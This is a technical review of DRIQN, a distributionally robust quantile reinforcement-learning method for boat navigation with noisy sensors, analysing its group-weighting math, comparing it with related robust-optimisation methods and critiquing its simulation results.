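1. Give each constraint a multiplier $\lambda_j \ge 0$ and add the constraints to the objective:

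$$\tfrac12 \|\Delta\|^2 + u + \sum_{j} \lambda_j \big( f_j + \nabla f_j \cdot \Delta - u \big).$$

2. Collect the terms in $u$, which gives $u\,(1 - \sum_j \lambda_j)$. Minimising over $u$ would drive this to minus infinity unless the multipliers add up to 1, so they must be a set of weights.
3. Set the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero. The best step is minus the weighted sum of the group gradients:

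$$\Delta = -\sum_{j} \lambda_j \nabla f_j.$$

4. Substitute this step and reverse the sign, which leaves a quadratic program in the weights:

$$\min_{\lambda} \; \tfrac12 \Big\| \sum_j \lambda_j \nabla f_j \Big\|^2 - \sum_j \lambda_j f_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lambda_j \ge 0, \;\; \sum_j \lambda_j = 1.$$

The second term favours groups with large losses. The first favours weights for which the combined gradient is short.

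Suppose the network has two parameters, and the gradients are (1, 0) for fog and (0, 1) for calm weather. With losses of 1.4 and 1.0, the program becomes

$$\min_{\lambda} \; \tfrac12 \big(\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2\big) - 1.4\,\lambda_1 - 1.0\,\lambda_2.$$

Replacing $\lambda_2$ with $1 - \lambda_1$ and setting the derivative to zero gives $2\lambda_1 - 1.4 = 0$. The weights are therefore 0.7 for fog and 0.3 for calm weather, and the step is (−0.7, −0.3). The predicted loss falls from 1.4 to 0.7 in fog and from 1.0 to 0.7 in calm weather.

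### When one group takes all the weight

For any two losses with these gradients, the weight on the first group is

$$\lambda_1 = \tfrac12 \big(1 + f_1 - f_2\big),$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. A gap of 1 or more puts all the weight on the worse group. If the fog loss were 2.4, DRIQN would ignore the calm gradient altogether, and the predicted losses after the step would be 1.4 and 1.0. Zhang and colleagues argue that their theorem proves DRIQN uses data better than methods that rely on the worst group alone. When the gap is this large, DRIQN is one of those methods.

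The threshold depends on the length of the gradients. If the two gradients are still perpendicular but both have length $\ell$, the formula becomes $\lambda_1 = \tfrac12\big(1 + (f_1 - f_2)/\ell^2\big)$. With losses of 1.4 and 1.0, fog gets a weight of 0.55 when the gradients have length 2, and all the weight when they have length 0.5. Gradients usually shrink as training settles, so if one condition's loss stays higher because it is noisier, that condition can eventually get all the weight.

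Larger rewards also bring the update closer to one based on the worst group alone. Multiplying every reward by 10 makes large Huber losses about ten times as big but leaves their slopes with respect to the predictions unchanged, so the gaps between the groups' losses grow much more than the gradients. The large rewards and penalties in DRIQN's task make large errors likely, at least early in training.

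Sampling error can have the same effect. In the earlier example with 32 transitions from each group, each mean loss has a standard error of about 0.7, so the measured gap between two groups has a standard error of about 1. If the true losses are equal and the gradients are perpendicular with length 1, nearly a third of updates put all the weight on one group by chance.

### A missing square

The problem printed in DRIQN's paper penalises the length of the step, $\|\Delta\|$, instead of half its square, which changes the answer. In the two-group example, a step of length $t$ in the direction (−1, 0) would add a penalty of $t$ and lower the largest loss by $t$, as long as $t$ is at most 0.4. The sum of the largest loss and the penalty is therefore 1.4 for all of these steps, including no step at all, and no other step gives a lower sum. If the gradients had length 0.5, the penalty for any step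 would exceed the reduction in the largest loss, so training would stop while both losses could still fall.

However, the paper's theorem gives a unique best step and the dual program derived above, and both require half the squared length. The missing square therefore looks like a misprint in the problem statement, not an error in the method. *Nonlinear Regression without i.i.d. Assumption* (Xu and Xuan, 2018) derives the same dual from the squared version and proves that every nonzero step points in a direction that lowers the largest group loss.

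Zhang and colleagues take their proof from *Towards Scalable and Fast Distributionally Robust Optimization for Data-Driven Deep Learning* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Qing Xu co-wrote both that paper and the 2018 one, which explains why the formulas match so closely.

Xu and Xuan tested their method on two problems. In the first, they fitted a straight line to 1,517 points, 1,500 of which were copies of three points. The true slope was 1.75. Least squares gave 0.47 because the copies dominated the average, while minimising the largest error gave 1.76. The second test used 20,000 photographs of faces, 5% of them with glasses, split into 20 groups so that one group held all the photographs with glasses. After 100 iterations, a small network trained to minimise the largest group loss had an average accuracy of 74.5%, compared with 41.8% for ordinary training. But only 6.5% of the photographs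 in the full dataset show glasses, so on a test set with that mix, a program that always answered "no glasses" would beat both. The result suggests only that the method makes faster progress on rare cases early in training.

### Convergence

Zhang and colleagues give a convergence rate of $T^{-1/2}$, where $T$ is the number of updates, so halving the error would take four times as many updates. They cite work by Hazan, Agarwal and Kale on online convex optimisation, which deals with sequences of convex (bowl-shaped) losses. A Q-network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the result does not carry over.

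The theory comes closest to applying in the last layer. The quantile Huber loss is convex in the predicted quantile, and if the last layer is linear, the prediction is linear in that layer's weights. The group losses would then be convex in those weights if the earlier layers and the targets were fixed. But both change during training, and the targets change because they are computed from the network's own predictions.

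When the update is computed from random batches, the same transitions determine both the group weights and the group gradients. A batch with unusually large fog errors therefore also gives those errors more weight, so the average direction over many batches can differ from the direction computed from the full data.

Xu and Xuan (2025), in *A Robust Algorithm for Non-IID Machine Learning Problems with Convergence Analysis*, prove convergence under conditions that a replay buffer does not meet. Their algorithm computes exact losses and gradients over all the data, then tries a step of length 1 and halves it until the largest loss falls by enough. They show that any point the parameters converge to is stationary, so no direction gives an immediate decrease in the largest loss. Such a point is a global minimum if the losses are convex, but for a neural network it may be only a local minimum or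 a saddle point. DRIQN uses random batches, and its description includes no such test of the step length, so even the guarantee of stationarity does not apply to it.

### Gradient substitution

DRIQN applies the weighted gradient only to the network's last layer, which outputs the quantiles. Zhang and colleagues call this gradient substitution.

1. Draw a batch from each noise group and compute the mean losses $f_j$.
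2. Compute the gradient of each $f_j$ with respect to the last layer's weights.
3. Solve the quadratic program for the group weights $\lambda_j$.
4. Replace the last layer's ordinary gradient with $\sum_j \lambda_j \nabla f_j$.
5. Update the earlier layers with scaled-down gradients and a learning rate that decays from 0.0001 to 0.000001.

Changing only the last layer is also an idea from Shen and colleagues, who worked on image recognition. Zhang and colleagues argue that it preserves the features the earlier layers have learned, and in their tests it worked better than replacing the gradients of all four layers. The main text describes the scaling of the earlier layers' gradients as appropriate but doesn't give a factor, so anyone reproducing DRIQN has to choose one.

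Substitution also reduces the computation the method needs. If the last layer had 64 inputs and nine outputs, one for each action, it would have 585 parameters including the offsets, and computing a separate gradient for each of four groups would take little time. Zhang and colleagues give the complexity as $O(J^3)$, but that covers only solving the quadratic program. The agent still has to run every batch through the whole network and compute gradients for the earlier layers.

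Computing the update from the last layer alone makes it less reliable at reducing the worst-group loss. The predicted fall in the group losses assumes that the earlier layers stay fixed, and a change in those layers can raise the worst loss again. The last layer is also limited to the features it receives. If the earlier layers produce the same features for a foggy scan and a clear one, the last layer has to give both scans the same values, and the group weights affect only how those values compromise between the two.

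### Exponentiated weights

The standard algorithm for group DRO keeps its group weights from one update to the next. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, start with equal weights $q_j$ and raise the weight of a group when its loss is high. If every batch contains all the groups, the update is

$$q_j \leftarrow \frac{q_j\, e^{\eta_q f_j}}{\sum_k q_k\, e^{\eta_q f_k}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_j q_j \nabla f_j,$$

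where $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. In the two-group example with $\eta_q = 0.1$, the weight on fog rises from 0.50 to only 0.51 after one update. If the losses stayed at 1.4 and 1.0, it would reach 0.70 after about 21 updates and 0.98 after 100. A single unlucky batch has little influence, whereas DRIQN recomputes its weights from scratch every time. On the other hand, exponentiated weights respond slowly when a different group becomes the worst.

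These weights depend only on the losses, so the algorithm can combine the losses and compute one gradient. Sagawa and colleagues report a running time within 5% of ordinary training. For convex losses, they prove that the error of the averaged parameters shrinks as $T^{-1/2}$. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) treats the problem as a game between two learning algorithms, one that chooses the parameters and one that chooses the group weights. How far each algorithm falls short of its best fixed choice in hindsight then limits how far the worst-case loss is from its minimum.

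The number of examples needed also depends on how they are sampled. The basic version of Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm draws one example from one group per update. According to *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023), the algorithm's guarantee requires a number of examples that grows roughly with the square of the number of groups. Drawing one example from every group makes this number grow roughly in proportion to the number of groups, so with eight groups it requires about an eighth as many examples. DRIQN also samples every group at each update, but these guarantees require convex losses.

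Sagawa and colleagues' experiments are relevant to how much of DRIQN's benefit could come from equal sampling alone. They compared ordinary training, training with equal sampling, and group DRO on three classification tasks: telling water birds from land birds when the background can be misleading, identifying hair colour in photographs, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives each method's accuracy on the worst group.

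| Task | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling achieved most of the gain on the two image tasks but none of it on the sentence task, where the network fitted the rare group very closely and did worse on the others. Sagawa and colleagues also construct a non-convex example in which the best worst-case loss is 0.6, but every fixed set of weights leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0. Adaptive weights can therefore help where balanced batches do not.

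Their results also show that group DRO can fail when networks memorise small groups. With standard settings, the networks fitted almost every training example, so all the group losses approached zero and group DRO had little loss left to reweight. On the hair-colour task, it scored 41.1% on the worst group, the same as ordinary training. Stopping training early raised its score to 88.3%. A boat's TD losses are unlikely to approach zero because the targets are noisy, but the network could still memorise a few foggy trips.

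One remedy is to add $C/\sqrt{n_j}$ to each group's loss, where $n_j$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tunable constant. This gives small groups more weight to offset their greater risk of overfitting. It raised worst-group accuracy on the bird data from 84.6% to 90.5%. DRIQN could use the same correction by changing $f_j$ in its quadratic program.

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) also guards against errors in each group's recorded data. It replaces every training example with a nearby one that has a higher loss, subject to a penalty for moving far from the original. It then updates the group weights and the parameters in turn, much as Sagawa and colleagues do. This could help if the recorded fog differs slightly from the fog at sea, but searching for a higher-loss neighbour of every example requires more computation.

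### Multiple-gradient descent

Multiple-gradient descent, a method for optimising several objectives at once, chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$\min_{\lambda} \; \tfrac12 \Big\| \sum_j \lambda_j \nabla f_j \Big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lambda_j \ge 0, \;\; \sum_j \lambda_j = 1.$$

This is DRIQN's quadratic program without the losses. If all groups have the same loss, the missing term is constant, so both methods take the same step.

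Multiple-gradient descent and DRIQN differ most when the gradients conflict. Suppose the losses are again 1.4 in fog and 1.0 in calm weather, but the gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so improving one condition harms the other. Multiple-gradient descent gives the groups equal weights, the gradients cancel, and training stops. DRIQN's weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so its step is (−0.2, 0), which lowers the predicted loss in fog to 1.2 and raises the predicted loss in calm weather to 1.2.

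The next table returns to the perpendicular gradients and compares the methods after one full step, with a learning rate of 1.

| Method | Weights (fog, calm) | Predicted losses (fog, calm) | Gradients per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.5 | One |
| Worst group only | 1, 0 | 0.4, 1.0 | One |
| Exponentiated weights, first update | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.89, 0.51 | One |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.5 | One per group |
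| DRIQN | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.7 | One per group |

DRIQN has the lowest maximum because its quadratic program assumes exactly this step length. Neural networks train with much shorter steps. With a learning rate of 0.001 and constant gradients, DRIQN's losses would be about 0.77 and 0.63 after 1,000 updates. Following the worst group alone would lower the fog loss to 1.0 in 400 updates, then alternate between the groups and bring both losses to 0.7. At realistic learning rates, the case for mixing gradients therefore depends more on stability than on speed. Sagawa and colleagues observed instability in some settings with an earlier algorithm that picked the worst group at every iteration, but their remedy was to change the weights gradually, which DRIQN does not do.

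## Why the noisiest condition can dominate training

DRIQN's group weights depend on the size of each group's loss, and a loss can be large for two reasons. The network may still predict badly in that condition, in which case more training helps. Or the outcomes may vary so much that even the best predictor often misses them. Let $R_j(\theta)$ be the expected loss on group $j$, and $R_j^*$ the lowest loss that the network could reach if it trained on that group alone. Then

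$$R_j(\theta) = R_j^* + \big(R_j(\theta) - R_j^*\big).$$

The first term is the irreducible loss, and the second is the excess risk, which some papers call regret. Worst-group training compares groups by their total loss, so a group with a high irreducible loss can remain the worst even when the network has nothing more to learn from it.

For squared loss, Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, trace the difference to the variance of the targets. If $h(X)$ is the prediction for a reading $X$, $Y$ is the target and $h_0(X)$ is the target's true mean, then

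$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h(X)-Y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(h(X)-h_0(X))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid X)\big].$$

The variance term is the same for every predictor, so it does not affect training on a single group. But it differs between groups, so it can determine which group has the largest loss.

### A constant and a coin

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, prove with a small example that the noisiest condition can dominate training. Every number in one group is 0.1, and each number in the other is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as the estimate for both groups, under squared loss.

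On the constant group, an estimate of 0.3 has a loss of $(0.3-0.1)^2 = 0.04$, and an estimate of 0.6 has a loss of $(0.6-0.1)^2 = 0.25$. On the coin group, an estimate of 0.3 is off by 0.3 half the time and by 0.7 the other half, so its loss is $(0.09+0.49)/2 = 0.29$. An estimate of 0.6 has a loss of $(0.36+0.16)/2 = 0.26$.

| Estimate | Loss, constant | Loss, coin | Worst loss | Excess risk, constant | Excess risk, coin | Worst excess risk |
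|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

DRO chooses 0.6 over 0.3 because its worst loss is slightly lower. This choice lowers the coin group's loss by 0.03 but raises the constant group's loss by 0.21. The coin's variance adds 0.25 to its group's loss whichever estimate DRO chooses. Minimising the worst excess risk instead gives 0.3, which is midway between the true means of 0.1 and 0.5.

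The problem remains if any estimate is allowed, not just the two candidates. DRO would then choose 0.5, the coin's mean, and the constant group would have no influence. The excess-risk method would still choose 0.3.

Agarwal and Zhang also give a case where DRO makes the better choice. Three predictors have the following losses on two groups, with 0.51 standing in for a value just above 0.5.

| Predictor | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Worst loss | Worst excess risk |
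|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The excess-risk method selects B, whose loss is 0.01 lower than C's on group 1 but 0.5 higher on group 2. DRO selects C, which is arguably the right choice. The excess-risk method goes wrong because it compares each predictor's loss on group 1 with predictor A's loss of zero, and no predictor with a tolerable loss on group 2 comes near that. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that overfitting could cause this in practice. For example, if a network had memorised a few calm trips, every shared network would look poor in calm weather by comparison.

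### The same effect in quantile learning

DRIQN uses a quantile loss instead of a squared one, but noise raises this loss too. Suppose that the returns after some reading follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $s$, and that the network predicts every quantile perfectly. Without Huber smoothing, its expected loss at level $\tau$ is $s\,\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\tau))$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. The average over all levels is

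$$s\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(z)^2\, dz = \frac{s}{2\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.28\,s.$$

If returns have a standard deviation of 10 in calm weather and 30 in fog, even perfect predictions have average losses of about 2.8 and 8.5, respectively. If the network had an excess risk of 5 in calm weather and none in fog, its calm-weather loss would be about 7.8, so fog would still count as the worse group.

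Suppose the last layer has reached its lowest possible loss in fog, so the fog gradient is zero, while the calm loss is smaller but could still fall. DRIQN's quadratic program then gives fog all the weight, however steep the calm gradient is, so the last layer doesn't change. With random batches, the fog gradient would fluctuate around zero, and the last layer's updates would mostly reflect sampling noise.

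This concern comes from analysing the objective, not from measurements of DRIQN. Zhang and colleagues minimise the largest group loss without subtracting a baseline. But the Gaussian and Poisson noise in their main experiments has the same nominal intensity, so those two groups may have similar irreducible losses. The effect is more likely to matter when one group comes from a working sensor and another from a failing one.

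In the earlier example with clear weather and fog, the effect is strong but harmless. After a "clear" reading, going ahead leads to a collision with probability $p$, which is 0.1 in clear weather and 0.3 in fog. If the network predicts a probability of $q$, its average quantile loss is

$$30\,p(1-p) + 30\,(q-p)^2.$$

The first term is irreducible and equals 2.7 in clear weather and 6.3 in fog. A network that receives only the current reading must use the same $q$ in both conditions.

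| Training objective | Predicted chance of collision | Loss in clear weather | Loss in fog | Value of going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, 80% clear weather | 0.14 | 2.7 | 7.1 | +1.6 |
| Worst excess risk | 0.20 | 3.0 | 6.6 | −2 |
| Worst loss | 0.30 | 3.9 | 6.3 | −8 |

Worst-loss training fits fog exactly and ignores clear weather. Because fog is also the more dangerous condition, the boat makes the cautious choice and waits. But the noisiest condition isn't always the most dangerous. Gusty open water could make arrival times vary widely without causing any collisions, and worst-loss training might then focus on the gusts rather than on a calmer but rockier channel.

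Training on the returns of whole trips would not remove the problem. According to Nikolov and colleagues, the noise in these returns also depends on the state and action, as in one-step TD targets.

### Replay prioritised by TD error

Prioritised experience replay has a similar weakness at the level of single transitions. It draws transition $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\,\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon,$$

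where $\delta_i$ is the TD error, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps every transition in play, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the preference. The idea is to replay the transitions that the agent predicts worst. But a transition with an unpredictable outcome keeps a large TD error even after the agent has learned its mean correctly, so the agent goes on replaying it. Prioritised replay usually multiplies each update by a weight that partly or fully corrects for the uneven sampling. Group DRO has no such correction, because changing the weights is its purpose.

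Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, replace the TD error with an estimate of how much the agent can learn from a transition. Their method, UPER, separates two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty $\mathcal{E}$ is the part that learning can reduce, which they define as an excess risk. Aleatoric uncertainty $\mathcal{A}$ is the irreducible part. The priority is

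$$p_i = \tfrac12 \log\!\left(1 + \frac{\mathcal{E}}{\mathcal{A}}\right).$$

The formula comes from a simple Bayesian problem in which an agent has a Gaussian belief about a mean, with variance $\mathcal{E}$, and observes one sample with noise variance $\mathcal{A}$. The priority equals the amount by which the sample reduces the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the agent's belief. If $\mathcal{E}$ is 1 for two transitions and their noise variances are 1 and 9, the priorities are 0.35 and 0.05, and with $\alpha = 1$ the agent draws the cleaner transition about 6.6 times as often. With priorities based on TD error, it would instead draw the noisier one about 2.2 times as often.

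To estimate both quantities, UPER trains an ensemble of ten quantile predictors on different random subsets of the data. The variance across the quantiles of the averaged prediction gives $\mathcal{A}$. The disagreement between the predictors, plus the squared distance from their mean to the target, gives $\mathcal{E}$. The target is itself a noisy sample, so this estimate of $\mathcal{E}$ still contains some noise. Dividing by $\mathcal{A}$ compensates for this, so once the agent has learned every mean, the average priority is about the same at all noise levels instead of rising with the noise.

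Carrasco-Davis and colleagues first tested UPER on five slot-machine arms with the same average reward of 2. The standard deviation of the reward ranged from 0.1 on the least noisy arm to 2.1 on the noisiest. Prioritizing by TD error oversampled the noisy arms. UPER sampled the less noisy arms more often, learned faster and ended with a smaller error, close to that of a method that used the true distance from each mean.

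The second test was a grid maze with random rewards near the start and a larger, certain reward at the end. Noise made TD-error replay less effective because it repeatedly sampled the squares with random rewards, but it still learned faster than uniform replay. UPER learned faster than both.

Across 57 Atari games, UPER had a higher median score than ordinary prioritised replay and quantile agents with uniform or TD-error replay. It also beat an otherwise identical ensemble that used TD-error priorities, so the ensemble alone cannot explain the gain. UPER did somewhat worse on a few games, including Breakout and Krull, and each result averages only three training runs. On Pong, the ensemble took about 12% longer per iteration than a single quantile network on a GPU and 60% longer on a CPU. None of these tests involved faulty sensors or groups of conditions, but they support the view that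 raw TD error is a poor measure of what remains to be learned.

### Trusting noisy data less

Statisticians often do the opposite of worst-group training and give noisy data less weight. Mai and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty Estimation*, apply this to value learning. They estimate the variance $\sigma_i^2$ of each training target and weight its loss by

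$$w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_k 1/\sigma_k^2}.$$

Inverse-variance weighting gives two targets with variances of 1 and 9 weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If both are independent, unbiased measurements of the same value, the weighted average has a variance of $0.81 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 9 = 0.9$. Equal weights would give 2.5, and putting all the weight on the noisier target would give 9. The method depends on good variance estimates, since a target whose variance is underestimated can dominate the batch.

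Down-weighting the noisier condition is right when the correct action values are the same in every condition and only the noise in the training data differs. Suppose fog adds random scatter to the training targets but does not change the value of any action for a given reading. The boat can then learn what it needs for fog from calm data, which are less noisy.

Up-weighting the noisy condition is right when the correct action changes with the condition and the boat has to perform well in the noisy one. In the fog example, going ahead is worth +4 in clear weather and −8 in fog, and the variances of the return are 324 and 756. In a batch with equal numbers from each condition, inverse-variance weighting gives clear weather a total weight of 0.7 and fog 0.3. The estimated value of going ahead is then $0.7 \times 4 - 0.3 \times 8 = 0.4$, so the boat goes ahead in fog. With equal weights, the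 estimate would be −2 and the boat would wait.

An operator who needs a more precise estimate for fog can collect more foggy trips without changing fog's weight in the objective. The extra data reduce sampling error, and the weight still reflects how much performance in fog matters.

### Subtracting the irreducible loss

The direct remedy is to minimise the worst excess risk:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_j \big(R_j(\theta) - R_j^*\big).$$

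Agarwal and Zhang prove that, for bounded and sufficiently smooth losses, the worst excess risk of a predictor trained on $n$ examples approaches the best possible at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The designer first trains a separate predictor for each group and uses its loss as an estimate of $R_j^*$. The designer then trains the shared predictor to reduce the largest gap between its loss on a group and that group's estimate.

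In DRIQN, this would mean replacing each loss $f_j$ in the quadratic program with $f_j - b_j$, where $b_j$ is the estimated best loss. The gradients would stay the same, because $b_j$ does not depend on the shared network's parameters.

Agarwal and Zhang point to a related idea in reinforcement learning. In 2008, Antos and colleagues removed the residual variance from the squared TD error when learning from fixed data.

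Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm has to solve a complete training problem at every iteration. Zhang, Bai and colleagues developed a cheaper stochastic version, which learns the baselines and the shared model together:

1. Draw one example from each group.
2. Update a separate model for each group on that group's example.
3. Subtract the separate model's loss on the example from the shared model's loss.
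4. Raise the weights of the groups where this difference is large.
5. Update the shared model with the weighted gradients.

The new version reached a given level of excess risk 5.7 times as fast as the original on synthetic data and 6.9 times as fast on census data. Its guarantees require convex losses, and a Q-network's loss is not convex.

The synthetic data had six groups in which between 5% and 30% of the labels were wrong. Group DRO had the lower loss on the two noisiest groups, and the excess-risk method did on the other four. Both methods performed as designed, so the better choice depends on whether an operator cares more about the total error in the worst condition or about the avoidable part.

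Hastings and colleagues avoid computing $R_j^*$ explicitly. Their method trains an adversary $f$ to find a pattern in the errors of the predictor $h$:

$$\min_h \max_j \max_f \; \mathbb{E}_j\big[\,2\,(Y - h(X))\,f(X) - f(X)^2\,\big].$$

Write $e(X) = h_0(X) - h(X)$ for the predictor's systematic error. Random noise in $Y$ averages out, because $f$ depends only on the reading, and what remains inside the expectation is

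$$2\,e(X) f(X) - f(X)^2 = e(X)^2 - \big(e(X) - f(X)\big)^2.$$

The best adversary sets $f = e$, which leaves the squared systematic error and no noise term. This moment-based objective therefore focuses on the group where the predictor is most wrong on average.

One experiment compared the methods on 50 synthetic groups. Half followed the curve $x^2$ with heavy noise, and half followed $x^2 + 1$ with little noise. The distributionally robust optimization (DRO) fit moved towards the noisy groups' curve, while the excess-risk and moment-based fits both settled about halfway between the two curves.

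The second test used photographs of faces, grouped by hair colour and sex. With added noise, group DRO's accuracy on its worst group was 28.89 percentage points below that group's reference, compared with 10.00 for each of the other methods. On the standard version, the gap was 10.00 for group DRO and the excess-risk method and 13.33 for the moment-based one. Training on the standard version took about 4.8 hours with group DRO, 7.5 with the moment-based method and 12.5 with the excess-risk method. Removing the noise term therefore greatly improved worst-group accuracy when noise was added, but on the standard version it lengthened training without improving that accuracy.

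### The difficulty of estimating the best loss

All these remedies require some estimate of how well each group could be predicted. The excess-risk methods get this from separate models, and the moment-based method needs an adversary flexible enough to find each group's systematic errors. A rare condition provides little data for training either the separate models or the adversary. If a separate fog model memorises a few trips, its training loss is too low and fog receives too much weight, whereas a model that has barely learned gives fog too little weight because its loss is too high.

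To reduce computation when there are many groups, Zhang, Bai and colleagues mention using one reference model for all of them, such as the model with the lowest average loss. This is risky when fog is rare, because a reference model that neglects fog has a high loss there, and the shared network's poor predictions in fog would look acceptable by comparison.

In value learning, the lowest achievable loss also changes as the targets change, so a baseline computed early in training may be wrong later. To keep the baseline accurate, each group's separate model would have to keep learning from the same changing targets as the shared network.

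IQN's predicted quantiles could be used to estimate each group's baseline, the lowest achievable average quantile loss, if they are accurate for that group. The estimate is a quarter of the mean absolute difference between two independent draws from the predicted return distribution. In the fog example, the pooled network predicts a 14% chance of collision in either weather, which gives both groups a baseline of 3.6, while the true values are 2.7 and 6.3.

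### Low loss and safe navigation

Excess risk measures the quality of an agent's predictions, so even a perfect estimate of it would not measure the boat's safety. An agent can predict a collision perfectly without avoiding it. The next table applies the formula above to a boat whose agent knows the exact chance of collision and goes ahead after a "clear" reading.

| Chance of collision | Average quantile loss | Expected return |
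|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | +4 |
| 30% | 6.3 | −8 |
| 50% | 7.5 | −20 |
| 90% | 2.7 | −44 |
| 100% | 0 | −50 |

The loss is highest when the chance of a collision is 50%, and it is zero when the boat always crashes. The excess risk is zero in every row. We therefore can't use either measure to rank these conditions by danger.

A low TD loss does not guarantee accurate values, because the TD error compares one prediction with the next. With $\gamma = 0.99$, raising every value estimate by 10 changes each nonterminal TD error by only 0.1. Accuracy also matters only where it affects the choice of action. An error of 3 points does no harm if the best action leads by 20, but an error of 1 point can send the boat the wrong way if two actions are nearly equal. The group loss does not account for whether an error changes the chosen action.

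A designer who wants to protect the worst group's return can put that return into the objective, as Liu, Iloglu and colleagues do in their warehouse method, but this still relies on accurate predictions of the return.

A higher return does not necessarily mean fewer collisions. At the lowest noise level in DRIQN's tests, when both agents chose the action with the highest mean, the average final reward was 26.87 for DRIQN and 13.47 for ordinary IQN, but both collided in 37% of trials.

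## Results in simulated boat navigation

Zhang and colleagues tested DRIQN in the simulator that Lin and colleagues built for their boat planner, with noise added to the sensors. Each map has four whirlpools and six obstacles in random places. The team trained agents with nine random seeds, for 1.5 million steps each. Every 10,000 steps, they evaluated the agents on 15 maps generated in advance, with a new start and goal each time.

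The main experiments use Gaussian noise, whose errors follow a bell curve, and Poisson noise, the variation found in counts of random events such as arriving photons. Zhang and colleagues set the noise level to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. The level relates to the variance of the errors, but the size of the errors also depends on the sensor's range of values. The main text gives no conversion to metres, so an operator could not match a level to a particular fog or LiDAR.

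The simulations compared DRIQN with four other methods. Two are classical planners that need no training. In the artificial potential field (APF) method, the goal attracts the boat and every LiDAR reflection repels it. The Bug algorithm steers the boat straight toward the goal and follows the edge of any obstacle in the way. The other two methods are DQN and ordinary IQN. Both IQN and DRIQN were tested with a greedy strategy, which takes the action with the highest mean return, and with the adaptive strategy, which lowers the CVaR level $\alpha$ as the nearest obstacle gets closer.

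The same four authors later published the work at IJCAI, a large AI conference, under a new title, *Perturbation-Resilient Autonomous Navigation with Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). All DRIQN figures below come from the December 2025 version, and the conference version may have revised them.

### Success, collisions and timeouts

Each cell in the table gives the percentages of runs that ended in success, collision and timeout, in that order.

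| Method | Noise 0.6 | Noise 0.4 | Noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APF | 11 / 81 / 8 | 25 / 55 / 20 | 3 / 53 / 44 |
| Bug algorithm | 22 / 71 / 7 | 11 / 46 / 43 | 26 / 33 / 41 |
| DQN, greedy | 4 / 57 / 39 | 3 / 57 / 40 | 2 / 57 / 41 |
| IQN, greedy | 37 / 57 / 6 | 50 / 45 / 4 | 61 / 37 / 2 |
| IQN, adaptive | 31 / 60 / 9 | 36 / 51 / 13 | 46 / 38 / 16 |
| DRIQN, greedy | 42 / 55 / 2 | 55 / 42 / 4 | 63 / 37 / 1 |
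| DRIQN, adaptive | 30 / 50 / 20 | 39 / 46 / 15 | 33 / 49 / 18 |

The fairest comparison is between greedy DRIQN and greedy IQN, which differ mainly in how they are trained. DRIQN's success rate was higher by 2 percentage points at noise level 0.2 and by 5 points at 0.4 and 0.6. Its collision rate matched IQN's at 0.2 and was lower by 3 points at 0.4 and 2 points at 0.6. As noise rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the success rate fell by 24 points for IQN and 21 points for DRIQN, so DRIQN did not prevent most of the decline.

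Zhang and colleagues also tested four noise types at a slightly lower intensity. Salt-and-pepper noise makes individual readings jump to extreme values, as a malfunctioning sensor might, and occlusion noise imitates a partial sensor failure. Greedy DRIQN succeeded in 58% of runs and collided in 41%, while greedy IQN succeeded in 54% and collided in 44%. The 4-point lead in success rate is similar to the leads with two noise types, so this test does not show that worst-group training is more useful when there are more types of noise.

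The results for the other baselines are hard to interpret. Without sensor noise, on maps with the same numbers of whirlpools and obstacles, Lin and colleagues measured success rates of 94% for greedy IQN, 90% for APF, 88% for DQN and 66% for the Bug algorithm. In the DRIQN experiments, DQN reached the goal in at most 4% of runs in the main test and did no better with less noise. APF did worst at the lowest noise level. If noise were the main cause, success should rise as noise falls, so something else in the set-up probably hurt both methods. Lin and colleagues had trained for 3 million steps on maps of increasing difficulty and tested between fixed corners of the map. Zhang and colleagues trained for half as long and used random starts and goals. Runs without noise would have separated the effect of noise from that of these other changes, but they reported none.

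### The headline percentages

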